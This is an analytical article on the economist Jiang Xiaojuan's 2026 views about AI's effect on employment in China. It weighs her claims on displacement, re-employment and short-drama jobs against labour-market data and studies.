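# Jiang Xiaojuan on artificial intelligence, large models and employment in China

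## Who Jiang Xiaojuan is and what she has said about AI and jobs

Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓) is a Chinese economist and a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's central government. In speeches and articles in 2026, she argued that artificial intelligence disrupts jobs in a different way from earlier technologies, but that it also creates work, and that China should change its taxes and social protection in response.

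Jiang mostly discusses large models, which are AI systems that have learned from very large amounts of data and can write, code, translate and do many other tasks. ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek run on such models. An AI agent is a large model that plans and carries out a series of actions without a person directing each step. Jiang regards large models and agents as the main carriers of AI technology at present, according to Tsinghua PBCSF (2026), the Tsinghua University finance school that hosted her at a forum in May. Agents matter most to her argument about employment. Caixin Global's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026) paraphrases her warning in June that past technologies merely assisted people, whereas modern AI can act autonomously, and that its impact on jobs is therefore unprecedented.

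### Her posts and her influence

Chinese news reports usually introduce Jiang Xiaojuan as a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, director of the National Data Expert Advisory Committee and former deputy secretary-general of the State Council. Caixin's *江小涓：AI时代新旧岗位再就业接口不畅，应加大救济力度* (2026), a June report on why laid-off workers may struggle to find new jobs, gives all three titles.

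Readers abroad are likely to give the most weight to Jiang's State Council title, which she no longer holds. As a deputy secretary-general, she helped run the General Office, which coordinates the ministries and issues documents on the government's behalf. She therefore knows how a proposal becomes policy in Beijing and probably still knows many of the people involved. But her professorship gives her no authority over policy, and the committee she directs is an advisory body on data, while other parts of the government handle employment and tax. Trivium China's *Policy advisors advocate for taxing AI* (2026) correctly calls her an advisor, and her proposals are not government plans.

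It is hard to tell from outside how much Jiang's advice influences policy. On 23 October 2026 the General Office issued its own guidelines on AI and employment, the October 2026 Opinions. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks in six areas, including stronger social security for people in flexible employment, the Chinese policy term for work outside a standard labour contract, such as gig, freelance and platform work. Jiang had called for stronger safety nets four months earlier, but that overlap alone does not show that she influenced the guidelines. The dates weaken the case for her influence, because the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security was already drafting a document on AI's impact on the job market by 27 January, when Li (2026) reported it in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*. Officials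 may still have consulted Jiang during the drafting.

She also sometimes explains government policy. According to Sina Finance's *江小涓谈AI对就业的影响* (2026), she told the Bund Summit in Shanghai in October that China is introducing more flexible relief for people who lose their jobs. In the same session she recommended tax rules that favour firms that keep or add staff. A short press summary can easily confuse her descriptions of policy with her recommendations.

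### Her statements in 2026

The sources used here begin in March 2026, and Jiang may well have spoken about large models and jobs before then. The earliest is a Caixin piece of 24 March, headlined with a call for caution about AI that only saves labour. The headline of another Caixin piece, dated 17 June, is that the shock to employment is close and that the government should build a new kind of social security system faster.

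Only two of the main sources give her own words at any length. One is her August essay for Caixin, *江小涓：AI人文研究中的“已然、或然和应然”* (2026). The other is Caixin's June report, which prints a long quotation from her talk at the Fangtang Forum, organised by a Tsinghua University research institute, but doesn't give the talk's exact date. The others summarise what she said. The Bund Summit account is the weakest guide to her wording because it is Sina Finance's repost of another outlet's report and contains no direct quotation. 一行's report for the business news outlet Yicai, *江小涓：AI带来经济增长新动能，还带来便利与平权* (2026), covers her November speech, which dealt with consumption and touched on work only in claiming that AI lets more ordinary people create.

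| Date in 2026 | Venue | Subject | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Tsinghua PBCSF Global Finance Forum, Chengdu | Productivity in services; when to regulate AI | Organiser's summary in English (Tsinghua PBCSF) |
| 17 June | Caixin Summer Summit | The shock to jobs, safety nets and a possible AI substitution tax | Reporter's paraphrase (Caixin Global) |
| Reported 26 June | Fangtang Forum | Why laid-off workers may not find similar jobs elsewhere | Direct quotation in a news report (Caixin) |
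| 4 August | Essay on Caixin's opinion pages | Which questions about AI have agreed answers | Her own text (Caixin) |
| 19–22 October | Bund Summit, Shanghai | Effects so far, new jobs in short dramas, tax incentives for employers | Repost of a reporter's summary (Sina Finance) |
| 6 November | Hongqiao Forum, Shanghai | AI, consumption and access to culture | Reporter's summary (一行) |

The June headline describes the shock as close at hand, but in the October summary Jiang judges the effect so far to be not very serious, with no large-scale direct layoffs yet and entry-level white-collar jobs affected most. These statements are consistent if the first was a forecast and the second described the situation at the time, and she did add in October that the effects would continue to emerge. Editors usually write headlines, so "close at hand" may not be her phrase.

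Her October reading was similar to that of Cai Fang, another senior economist from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Cai told the same summit that the shock had not yet reached the macroeconomic data anywhere in the world, though some hiring data showed early signs (亓, 2026, *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期*). Cai called this a brief quiet period and a rare chance to prepare.

### The Chengdu panel: growth first, and a light hand

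In remarks in Chengdu in May, Jiang said she saw productivity gains in services as an important new driver of China's long-term growth. Economists have traditionally seen services as having low productivity that rises slowly. A barber today cuts roughly as many heads of hair in an hour as a barber did fifty years ago, while a car factory makes far more cars per worker. Overall growth therefore tends to slow as services take up a larger share of an economy, a pattern Jiang noted in many advanced economies. The service share of China's economy is now rising quickly, but she argued that digital and intelligent technologies raise efficiency more in services than anywhere else, so productivity gains in many service industries can offset the slowdown.

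Tsinghua PBCSF records no remarks by her on employment that day. But her growth argument bears directly on jobs, because higher productivity in services means that each unit of output needs fewer workers. Employment in the sector then holds up only if people buy enough additional services. Cai Fang gave contrasting advice in October. He wanted industrial policy to cultivate industries, including services, where productivity is low but demand can grow a great deal, and to make jobs and incomes less dependent on individual productivity. Cai saw these industries as a cushion for employment, whereas Jiang's Chengdu remarks treated them as the place where AI should raise output per worker.

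She wanted strict, preventive regulation of anything that seriously endangers the state or society. For the rest she preferred responsive regulation, which deals with problems as they appear, because the technology changes too fast for anyone to predict its direction. In support, she argued that models and agents need users to survive, and that nobody will use one that carries out malicious attacks or other deliberate wrongdoing. She added that public opposition, in China and abroad, had several times forced quick corrections over data use, security or values before governments knew of the problem. The organiser's summary names none of these cases, so the claim is hard to check.

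The mechanism may help with security or privacy, but it does little for employment. When a company replaces ten clerks with an AI agent, the company is the satisfied user. The clerks are not customers, so they cannot put pressure on the provider by taking their business elsewhere. Jiang did not distinguish between users and displaced workers in Chengdu, but when she addressed jobs a month later, she called for government safety nets rather than leaving the matter to users.

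### The August essay: three kinds of question

When asked in Chengdu for a key word for AI in 2030, Jiang chose "consensus". In her August essay, she considers where consensus is possible and sorts questions about AI into what is already so (已然), what may be so (或然) and what ought to be so (应然).

Jiang treats events that have already happened and can be measured as a matter for science. People largely agree about them, and where views differ, they tend to converge as more facts come in. Her examples are that AI writes code at a high level and that generative large models are approaching humans in their ability to process information.

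She uses the label "may be so" for questions that belong to the humanities, rather than for forecasts. The people affected by these questions and those looking on have different experiences and reach different judgements. There is no common unit of measurement, more data does not bring the sides together, and disagreement is normal. Both of her examples concern work. One is whether AI replacing workers is still a worry if those who lose their jobs receive basic social security. The other is whether flexible platform work suits workers' own wishes better than a relatively stable job, such as one in a factory.

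The third term refers to what people should do or aim for. The essay's opening summary groups it with "may be so" and says society will face many questions of both kinds without consensus for a long time. She therefore advises that binding rules from public authorities leave room, and that there be ample space for what she calls distributed cooperation among different groups, presumably meaning that firms, workers and others work out their own arrangements.

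The scheme is useful for reading her other statements, but her examples fit it less neatly than she suggests. A survey can measure whether platform workers prefer their work to a factory job, but it cannot settle how much that preference should count if the factory job was never on offer. Similarly, on social security, people can agree on how many displaced workers receive benefits and still disagree about whether a benefit makes up for a lost occupation.

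A bigger gap concerns how many jobs AI will remove and how soon, the question economists argue over most. It is not "already so", because nobody can measure it yet, but it also doesn't belong with disputes that more data cannot resolve, because facts will eventually decide it. Waiting for agreement on such a question has a drawback, because the evidence arrives at the same time as the unemployment. Cai's argument for using the quiet period starts from this worry.

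Jiang's proposals include better social insurance and a possible levy on replacing workers. Better social insurance restricts nobody's use of AI, and a government can build it while people still disagree about the future. A levy would be a binding rule in a field that, by her own account, lacks consensus. That may be why, according to Caixin, she suggests only that China explore a new tax or a compensation fee.

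### China's labour market and the measures of AI's reach

More than 740 million people in China had jobs at the end of 2023 (China Daily, 2024), so even a small percentage of the workforce is a large number of people. The urban unemployment rate across all age groups averaged a moderate 5.2 percent in 2025. However, Asia Business Daily's *China to Create New Jobs with AI*, reporting on a March 2026 press conference by the minister for human resources, Wang Xiaoping, calls youth unemployment severe and puts the year's graduating class at 12.7 million, equal to about 1.7 percent of everyone in work. These graduates enter the job market within a few months and look largely for the entry-level office jobs that Jiang described in October as the most affected.

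Flexible employment is also growing. Farquharson (2026) surveys the debate among Chinese economists in *China's AI Jobs Problem* and reports that they attribute part of the rise in gig work to people displaced by AI. Some see such work as a safety net until new jobs appear, and others fear a slide into worse-paid and less productive jobs. As Cai Fang explained at the Bund Summit, China built its labour protections and social insurance closely around the employer, so workers without one fit the system badly. The answer to Jiang's question about whether platform work suits people therefore depends partly on what insurance comes with it.

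Task substitution means that a machine takes over particular tasks within a job, which may or may not end the job. A translator who lets a large model write the first draft and then corrects it keeps the job despite losing a task, at least while enough clients still pay for the correcting. Peking University BiMBA makes the same point with a chart from the American economist David Autor and colleagues, which separates technology's power to replace an occupation from its power to make the people in it more productive. In theory, the net effect of large models on employment is uncertain. 廖, 郭 and 赵 (2026), statisticians at Beijing Normal University, note that the models can raise overall demand for labour through productivity and industrial upgrading, but can also reduce openings in some occupations by taking over standardised tasks.

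Specialists can lose work to cheaper generalists who use a good AI model, as well as to AI working alone. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* quotes an analyst at the firm Plenum saying that almost anyone with AI tools can now do tasks that once required specialised training, especially in software development and multimedia.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a large model could do, not a count of lost jobs. Li (2025), in *Large language models affecting jobs*, cites an exposure index from Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin. In 2024 the index was 0.89 for editing and translation, up 0.09 from 2022, and 0.68 for the group covering human resources, administration, finance and law, up 0.04. 易, 林 and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能时代劳动力市场理论与结构计量研究*, cite research suggesting that AI may affect more than half of the tasks in over half of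 all occupations, with higher-paid occupations more exposed.

None of these numbers is a forecast of unemployment. A firm may leave an exposed task with its staff because clients want a person, mistakes are expensive or nobody has reorganised the work. The Peking University and Zhaopin researchers also found that actual recruitment in the most affected occupations shrank between 2022 and 2024, though weak demand in the wider economy could account for some of the fall.

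## How AI removes jobs and why finding another may be harder

Jiang gave two reasons in June why AI threatens workers more than earlier changes did. At the Caixin Summer Summit, she contrasted technology that helps people with AI that can work alone. At the Fangtang Forum, she explained why people who lose their jobs may not find similar ones elsewhere. The link between the two is an inference from her remarks, but the second is hard to explain without the first.

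### From assistant to substitute

Rising demand has often protected employment after a new technology arrived, but autonomous AI weakens that protection. A clerk with a word processor produces more letters in a day than one with a typewriter, but each letter still takes some of the clerk's time. If letters become cheaper and firms send many more of them, they may employ as many clerks as before. An AI agent, however, can read a routine complaint, check the order and issue a refund without a clerk, so a firm can handle twice as many of these complaints without hiring anyone.

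The claim, in Caixin Global's paraphrase, that past technologies "merely assisted" people is historically too strong. Automatic telephone exchanges took over the whole task of connecting calls, and operators lost their jobs. But an exchange could do nothing else, so a former operator could still become a typist or a receptionist. Large models have a much wider range. 廖 and colleagues note that earlier AI usually suited one field and was expensive to retrain for another, whereas a large model can move between tasks and affect the core business of many industries. Jiang's argument depends on both autonomy, which explains why an employer might do without a person, and range, which explains why employers in unrelated industries might do so at about the same time.

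Employers can also overestimate how much AI can do alone. A Caixin article on how AI is changing Chinese workplaces describes streaming platforms that dismissed contractors because managers believed AI could do their sorting work. Full-time staff had to do it instead, and delays followed.

### The re-employment interface

Jiang uses "re-employment interface" (再就业接口) to mean the link between the skills of a lost job and those that available jobs require. In the talk Caixin quotes, she gives the textile industry as an example of a working interface. Textiles declined as advanced manufacturing grew, but many textile jobs had close equivalents elsewhere, so laid-off workers could change employers and still use what they knew. With AI, she argued, someone who loses a post in one industry has in effect lost it in others too, because such posts are shrinking across industries. The new posts require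 completely different knowledge and skills. She made an exception for very specialised skills.

Changing industries can help workers when their industry declines, but not when their occupation does. When a textile mill closes, its bookkeeper and electrician have skills that hospitals and hotels also pay for. But when AI takes over bookkeeping, mills, hospitals and hotels all need fewer bookkeepers.

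Jiang's picture of the past is probably too favourable. Chinese state firms laid off tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century, many of them from textile mills, and many older workers never found comparable work. A weaver's skills were always harder to transfer than a bookkeeper's. Her argument still holds if changing jobs was easier then than it will be now, but it then becomes a claim about degree and needs data to support it.

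Suppose a 26-year-old clerk in Hangzhou answers written queries for an online clothing shop, and the shop fails because fashions change. She can stay in her occupation, because a bank, an airline and a phone company also employ people to answer queries and value her practice in calming angry customers.

Suppose the shop does well and buys an AI agent that answers most queries by itself. The bank, the airline and the phone company can buy much the same product, and within a year or two they all need fewer clerks. Vacancies are growing for people who design AI products, but the clerk's experience has not prepared her for that work. She may soon find a job as a courier, but she probably won't use most of what she learned as a clerk. In practice the three companies would adopt AI at different speeds, and the bank might keep people for fraud cases, so some similar jobs would still be open to her.

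Employers can make an occupation harder to enter without firing anyone. Suppose a city has 1,000 clerks in one occupation and 200 leave it each year. Employers must hire 200 people to keep all 1,000 posts. If AI lets them manage with 900, they hire only 100 that year, so a 10 percent cut in posts halves the number of openings. People looking for a first job would notice this early, as would any clerk who was laid off and needed a similar job.

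### Her October judgement

Jiang spoke on a panel about AI and productivity at the Bund Summit on 20 October, according to 常 (2026), in *周小川、Jason FURMAN等共话AI产生的宏观影响*. In Sina Finance's summary, she judged the shock not yet very serious because AI was still concentrated on office jobs whose work is supportive, repetitive and predictable. 常 reports her remarks on job creation, social security and tax, but no judgement of how serious the shock was.

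This judgement does not weaken her June argument, because a new kind of shock can still be small. The clerks' arithmetic shows how openings can disappear before layoffs begin.

Jiang's June and October statements are harder to reconcile on how widely AI affects jobs. At the Fangtang Forum in June she spoke of layoffs across all posts, but in October she described an effect centred on junior office work. If AI affects only those jobs, a displaced clerk can still move to other kinds of work, and the interface fails mainly for people who would otherwise have moved to another routine office job. The June argument applies to the wider workforce only if AI spreads well beyond junior office work. The October summary gives no timetable for the further effects she expects.

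Jiang's point that large-scale direct layoffs had not yet appeared is true of China as a whole but less true of its technology industry. PBS reported in August that Chinese technology giants had cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. One Beijing programmer lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. These cuts affect a small share of China's workforce, but they matter a lot to people looking for programming work.

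Evidence from abroad also suggests that few employers have cut jobs because of AI so far. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed 8,000 employers in 14 countries between June and August 2026. Mark Pearson, who heads its employment work, said only about 1 to 2 percent of employers using AI had cut jobs because of it. His remarks appear in 新浪财经's *2026外滩年会｜当AI重塑劳动力市场，制度应如何前瞻适配？* (2026), the transcript of another Bund Summit panel.

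### Whether the same posts are shrinking everywhere

A good test of Jiang's cross-industry claim would track vacancies for one occupation, such as customer service, separately in banking, retail, travel and other industries. The claim would have strong support if these vacancies fell together across industries after firms adopted AI, and fell faster than vacancies for work less exposed to AI. The Chinese evidence covers parts of this test.

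Caixin reports that hiring demand on the recruitment platform Zhaopin in the first quarter of 2026 was 29 percent lower than a year earlier for editing, 23 percent lower for customer service and 21 percent lower for visual design. Demand for AI skills rose by 73 percent. Many industries employ customer-service staff, so a 23 percent fall probably affects more than one of them. But the figures are not broken down by industry, and a slump in online retail alone could explain much of the drop. Caixin attributes layoffs to the slowing economy, while noting that AI lets companies maintain output with fewer people.

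Miao Yanliang, chief economist at the investment bank CICC, told a Shanghai forum in September that demand for junior staff had fallen steeply in investment banks, law firms and software development, as 申 (2026) reports in *从技术狂欢到经济账本*. This is the most direct statement about several industries, and it matches the pattern Jiang describes, at least for newcomers. However, 申 gives no figures for the three fields and does not make clear whether Miao meant China, so his statement is informed opinion.

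廖 and colleagues used a much stronger design and found less. They took more than 550,000 job advertisements that listed companies placed on Zhaopin between January 2022 and March 2024, and matched each one to an official Chinese occupation. They then compared occupations with higher and lower exposure before and after Chinese large models reached businesses in early 2023. Their equation is:

*Y*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(*Exposure*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ) + μᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

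Here *Y* is an outcome for occupation *i* in quarter *t*, such as its share of hiring or the pay on offer. *Post* equals one after the models arrive and zero before. μ removes fixed differences between occupations, λ removes effects common to all occupations in a quarter, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more the outcome changed in the more exposed occupations.

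For hiring shares, β₁ was 0.047 with a standard error of 0.036, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers then divided occupations by how well AI complements their workers. The share of hiring rose in the more complementary half. In the half where AI is more likely to replace workers, they found no clear decline, with an estimate of −0.013 and a standard error of 0.026.

That counts against the idea that replaceable posts were already shrinking in early 2024, at least in listed companies. It is weaker evidence about total hiring, even though the researchers conclude that large models had no obvious effect on it. They measure each occupation's share, and λ removes any change common to all occupations, so their results would not show a general fall in hiring. The shrinking recruitment that the Peking University and Zhaopin researchers found over much the same period may partly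 reflect such a fall. The advertisements also stop two years before Zhaopin's 2026 figures, and AI agents have improved greatly since then.

*Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a study of occupations' exposure to AI, covers the whole range of occupations but cannot settle the matter. The researchers gave three large models the official descriptions of Chinese occupations and asked whether access to such a model could halve the time the work takes without lowering its quality. Each model scored every occupation eight times, and the researchers averaged the results. The models' scores agreed fairly closely with human experts' scores for broader occupational groups (a correlation of 0.65).

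Chen and colleagues found higher exposure to AI in education and healthcare than in manufacturing, agriculture, mining and construction. They calculated each industry's score from its mix of occupations. An accountant therefore has the same exposure in a mine as in a hospital, and the mine scores lower because a smaller share of its staff work in highly exposed occupations. The method assumes Jiang's premise that AI affects the same job equally everywhere, so the results cannot confirm it.

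The study complicates Jiang's October description because it found that exposure was highest for non-routine analytical work and rose with pay, whereas she saw the current effect in repetitive junior jobs. Both can be right, because exposure measures what a model could speed up, and employers probably begin with tasks that are easy to hand over and check. If they later move on to analytical work, experienced professionals will face the problem that Jiang now sees mainly among juniors.

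### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Jiang also claims that displaced workers cannot easily move into the jobs that remain. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, offers the most direct evidence against this. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), she says companies prefer to freeze or reduce outside recruitment rather than dismiss current staff. Where small layoffs did occur, many of those laid off found new jobs quickly.

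Her account supports Jiang's October judgement and weakens the June argument. Frozen hiring mainly affects people entering the workforce, since a graduate who can't get a first job has no old job to move from. Jiang's mechanism concerns people with experience, and many of those in Zhang's account found work, but few people were looking at the same time. An interface that works for a small number of laid-off workers may fail when many clerks from many industries apply for the same vacancies.

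How quickly people find work is also an incomplete measure, because those who move to a worse job still lose the value of some of their skills. Caixin reported on Wu Qiong, a data analyst whose employer automated her repetitive tasks and laid her off. She found work in traditional manufacturing at 30 percent less pay. Official statistics would count her as employed despite this loss of earning power. This is only one case, and national figures on the pay of re-employed workers would be much more informative.

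In *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, a larger study of job advertisements from 2014 to 2024, 刘, 张 and 田 find signs of a similar downward move. They estimate that when a firm's AI exposure rises by one standard deviation, the flexible share of its demand for labour rises by 1.13 percentage points. Firms hired fewer full-time staff with little education and experience, and more flexible workers with similar backgrounds. They also required fewer skills of the flexible workers, because AI had simplified the tasks. New work is therefore open to these people, and it requires less of them than Jiang supposes, but it doesn't come with a standard contract.

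Her statement that new posts need completely different skills fits some jobs better than others. Zhaopin recorded an 81 percent rise in demand for AI product managers, whose work has little in common with answering complaints. But Li Qiang, a vice-president of Zhaopin, told Caixin that existing roles are merging, so translators now need to negotiate and manage communication between cultures. A translator can learn these skills more easily than a new profession. The merged jobs may still pay badly. One jobseeker found posts combining visual design, video editing and AI generation at 5,000 to 8,000 yuan, down from 10,000.

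Employers have also raised their entry requirements, though only slightly on average. In the study by 廖 and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's exposure to AI was associated with about 0.3 more years of required schooling, 0.1 more years of required experience and 330 yuan more in monthly pay. Such small average increases do not suggest that most displaced workers need a new education, but they may matter more to someone just below an employer's cut-off.

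Zhang and Li (2025), in *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, report that mismatches between workers and jobs are worsening across China's labour market, but that the mismatch in education is easing in occupations with high AI exposure. Higher entry requirements could produce this easing without making it easier for displaced workers to find new jobs. If an employer starts requiring a degree for a clerical job, a graduate who was overqualified for it now counts as a good match, but a clerk without a degree can no longer apply.

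Research on wages in an earlier period is more encouraging. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) compared the number of AI-related job postings in Chinese cities with 6,905 survey observations of workers' wages from 2016 to 2022. Wages were about 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher for each additional 1,000 postings in a city, or roughly 100 to 145 yuan a year at the sample's average annual wage of 48,398 yuan. Women gained more, especially in less skill-intensive service jobs, while there was no measurable effect for men.

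These results don't contradict Jiang. The sample includes only people in paid work, so it leaves out anyone who had lost a job and not found another. The wage data end in 2022, before Chinese businesses had large models, and the measure counts jobs that involve AI rather than jobs that AI has taken over. If anything, the gains fit her description of earlier technology as an assistant.

### How quickly new work arrives

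In his 2025 article *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, Cai Fang warns that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys and create them later. At the Bund Summit he explained that job losses can also come before productivity gains, because firms adopt AI unevenly, one link in a chain of work at a time. Cutting staff at one link saves money immediately, but output depends on the whole chain and may not rise. The streaming platforms are a small example of this, as the contractors had gone but the sorting was slower.

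Cai expects productivity to follow a J-curve, dipping or stagnating while firms reorganise and rising later. Higher productivity can eventually create new demand and jobs, but workers lose their income during the dip. In the worst case, he said, falling incomes would weaken spending and hold back the productivity gains. An estimate by Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to the White House, suggests that this process is still at an early stage. By Chang's account, Furman estimated that AI may have added between half and one percentage point in total to American productivity over the past five years, and did not rule out zero.

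Such gaps are easy to miss in history books, which record the jobs that eventually appeared. Cai cited the "Engels' pause", several decades of the first Industrial Revolution when British output grew quickly but workers' wages barely rose (reported by 亓). AI may leave less time to adjust. Xing Ziqiang, an economist who spoke at the September forum, said that it could spread much faster than past industrial revolutions and that new jobs might not appear as fast as old ones disappear, according to 紫牛新闻 (2026), in *AI新经济开始了？*. PBS reports findings from the research firm IDC that 47.5 percent of Chinese industrial enterprises said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6 percent a year earlier, though these figures don't show how much work the systems do.

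Cai also gave a reason to be careful with the hiring data. In the 新浪财经 transcript, he said that part of the fall is a real effect of AI, such as the drop in new programmers, but that other employers expect AI to change their needs and are neither hiring nor dismissing staff while they wait. They may start hiring again if AI disappoints them, but could lay people off if it meets their expectations.

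Jiang's and Cai's explanations differ on how long the harm is likely to last. If the main problem is the delay Cai describes, a displaced clerk needs enough income to last until suitable jobs appear. If Jiang is right about skills, the clerk may still be looking for work after new jobs appear, because other people get them.

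## How AI creates jobs: the case of film and short dramas

Jiang's main example of AI creating work comes from Chinese film and television. According to Sina Finance, she said at the Bund Summit that AI had replaced much of the production work on films and long series, and that employment there had fallen from 1.3 million people to 700,000. Meanwhile, short dramas, which are serials made mainly for phones with episodes lasting one to a few minutes, had created more than 1 million jobs. On these figures, the net gain is more than 400,000 jobs.

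She called the gain widely shared because the money did not go mainly to the leading studios. She said many ordinary people and young people could make dramas and earn something even if only a few thousand people watched.

### Where the figures come from

Sina Finance gives no source or dates for the figures, and China has no unified official statistics on short-drama employment to check them against. The closest published estimate is in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Zhang Dandan, the Peking University economist who described companies freezing recruitment. *China’s Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma, 2026) cites an earlier count by the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body.

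| Source of the figure | Year | Direct jobs | Indirect jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association, cited by Ma | 2024 | 219,000 | 428,000 | 647,000 |
| 张 and colleagues | 2025 | 690,000 | 1.34 million | 2.03 million |
| Jiang, in Sina Finance's summary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Over 1 million |

Jiang's figure lies between the direct and total estimates for 2025. Indirect jobs are those in hotels, catering, equipment hire and other businesses that serve the industry. 张 and colleagues estimated these from research in which each direct job in film and culture supports between 1.95 and 3 others, using the lowest number. The association's figures have the same ratio of indirect to direct jobs.

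If Jiang's figure of one million jobs includes indirect jobs, she counts them in the gains but not in the losses, even though hotels and caterers also lost business when long series stopped filming. Counting only direct jobs gives a net gain of 90,000 (690,000 people in short dramas minus her 600,000 lost jobs), far less than 400,000.

The new jobs also provide few days of work a year. 张 and colleagues estimate that short dramas used 36.85 million days of direct labour in 2025, or about 53 days for each of the 690,000 people. At 250 working days a year, that is equivalent to about 147,000 full-time jobs. A million jobs of 53 days each would provide 53 million days of work, so the 600,000 lost jobs would have provided more if they averaged over about 88 days a year. Film crews and actors also go from project to project, so some may have worked fewer days than that, but Jiang's headcounts don't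 show whether the industry now offers more work or less.

### How much of the change AI caused

Short dramas grew quickly before AI could make them cheaply. 张 and colleagues put the market at under 1 billion yuan in 2020, 37.4 billion in 2023 and about 100 billion in 2025. They attribute the growth to smartphones, platforms that use viewing data to choose what to make and recommend, and tired workers with only brief periods of free time. Couriers were among the first keen viewers. Guangming Daily's *当AI开始批量生产短剧* (2026) likewise describes short dramas growing on the mobile internet and platforms before shifting from live action to AI.

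In her November speech at the Hongqiao Forum, reported by 一行, Jiang described finding customers through tags as digitalisation and used "AI" for systems that understand what people want. She could credit AI with part of this growth if she used the term more loosely to include recommendation algorithms. But most of the jobs in 2025 depended on filming real people. Of the 690,000, about 450,000 worked in production teams, 207,000 were extras and 32,000 were main actors.

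AI contributed to the fall in film and series employment. In a November article on a study by the broadcasting regulator's research centre, Xinhua lists AI tools that shorten location scouting, save on extras and do rough cuts and colour correction. But the industry was already short of investment and viewers in August 2025, when the regulator relaxed its rules on historical subjects, length and release schedules, according to Caixin's *TV Industry Hopes for Dramatic Growth After Beijing Loosens Grip* (2025). In *顶流演员没戏拍，这一行怎么了*, 侯 (2026) mainly blames weak consumer spending. Short dramas probably took some viewers too. Average daily use of short-drama apps rose from 96 to 121 minutes between January and August 2025, according to the Peking University team.

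*专访汪海林* (2026), an interview with the screenwriter Wang Hailin by the entertainment outlet 凤凰网娱乐, cites an incomplete trade count of long series. By that count, producers started filming about 150 in 2025 and will start about 110 in 2026, a fall of 27 percent. The outlet warns against estimating job losses from this count. Jiang's figures imply a larger fall in jobs, 46 percent, so they probably cover more than one year. AI was much less able to replace a film crew in the earlier years.

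### AI-made dramas in 2026

In early 2026 ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and the short-drama app Hongguo, launched a video generator called SeeDance 2.0. Producers released about 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter, and AI made about 122,000 of them, according to Economic Daily's *短剧产业走向价值红利阶段* (2026). 正面连接's *短剧时代* (2026) gives a total of 490,000 dramas for the first three quarters, with an AI share above 90 percent. Guangming Daily's *AI重塑微短剧生态* (2026) puts the second-quarter share at only "over 60 percent", which is hard to reconcile with the other two unless the definitions differ.

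The change affected workers within weeks. Ma reports that Wang Benzhi was due to start as a production manager after the Chinese New Year holiday, but the company switched entirely to AI and no longer needed him. At one studio base in Xi'an, where seven or eight crews used to film at once, Ma found two. A producer there said that an 80-episode drama used to cost more than 400,000 yuan, including over 300,000 for actors, and that AI could cut the total to just over 100,000.

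Hengdian, a town of film studios in Zhejiang, had 4,016 new short-drama crews in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. After the holiday, actors queued for jobs as costumed characters at the town's tourist sites, and the day rate for small featured parts fell from as much as 600 yuan to 300, according to 央广网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026). CNN reporters Simone McCarthy and Joyce Jiang met an actor who worked seven days in June, down from about 25 days a month in the spring (*Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene*).

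Live-action filming continues. Some companies found that AI cost more than they expected because staff had to generate the same shot repeatedly. An actor told 央广网 that live filming at Hengdian had begun to recover in June. One Hangzhou company films with actors for five or six days and then spends 15 to 30 days on AI post-production, which saves it almost 60 percent on effects and locations.

AI-made dramas also need workers, but far fewer for each drama. A production firm told McCarthy and Joyce Jiang that five people can make an ordinary two-hour drama in about a week, or roughly 35 days of labour. The Peking University figures for 2025 imply about 1,000 days per drama, since the industry made a little over 3,000 a month. At 35 days each, the roughly 440,000 AI-made dramas produced in nine months would need some 15 million days of work, compared with 28 million for all short dramas over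 nine months at the 2025 average rate. The 15 million figure is probably too high, because many AI-made dramas must be simpler or shorter than the firm's example. AI production may therefore have made up for up to about half of the earlier work, and whether the rest remains depends on how much live filming survives.

In October, months after the slump began, Jiang gave her figure of over 1 million. If the figure describes 2025, it includes actors and crew whom AI has since put out of work.

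### Who gets the new work and what it pays

Some people who lost work in traditional film found jobs in short dramas. 张 and colleagues report that directors, producers and camera operators moved to short dramas as long series declined. 环球网 describes a stunt performer with more than ten years' experience who ran out of work, joined a new short-drama company in Hengdian in 2023 and became a producer. But about half of short-drama actors had no professional training, and many writers came from online fiction, so newcomers took a large share of the jobs.

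Moving from long series to short dramas did not always bring secure work. Xu Peng, an actor who had worked on long series, made nearly ten short dramas between July 2025 and the holiday in early 2026, choosing them over long series when both were available. In March he learned that the company he worked with had cut most of its live-action projects and given several scripts to AI. He now sells vegetables at markets near his home town (新民周刊, 2026).

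Others moved again, into AI production. For *在AI微短剧里，他们找到了就业新赛道* (2026), People's Daily interviewed Liu Kaixuan, a former live-action director in Zhengzhou who is now a "card-puller" (抽卡师), someone who generates clips repeatedly, as if drawing cards, until one is good enough to use. His directing experience probably helps him judge the results, so his old skills still have some use, contrary to what Jiang's argument about the re-employment interface would suggest. The head of his company says AI dramas have created far more jobs than they have destroyed, but he has a commercial interest in the claim and gives no figures.

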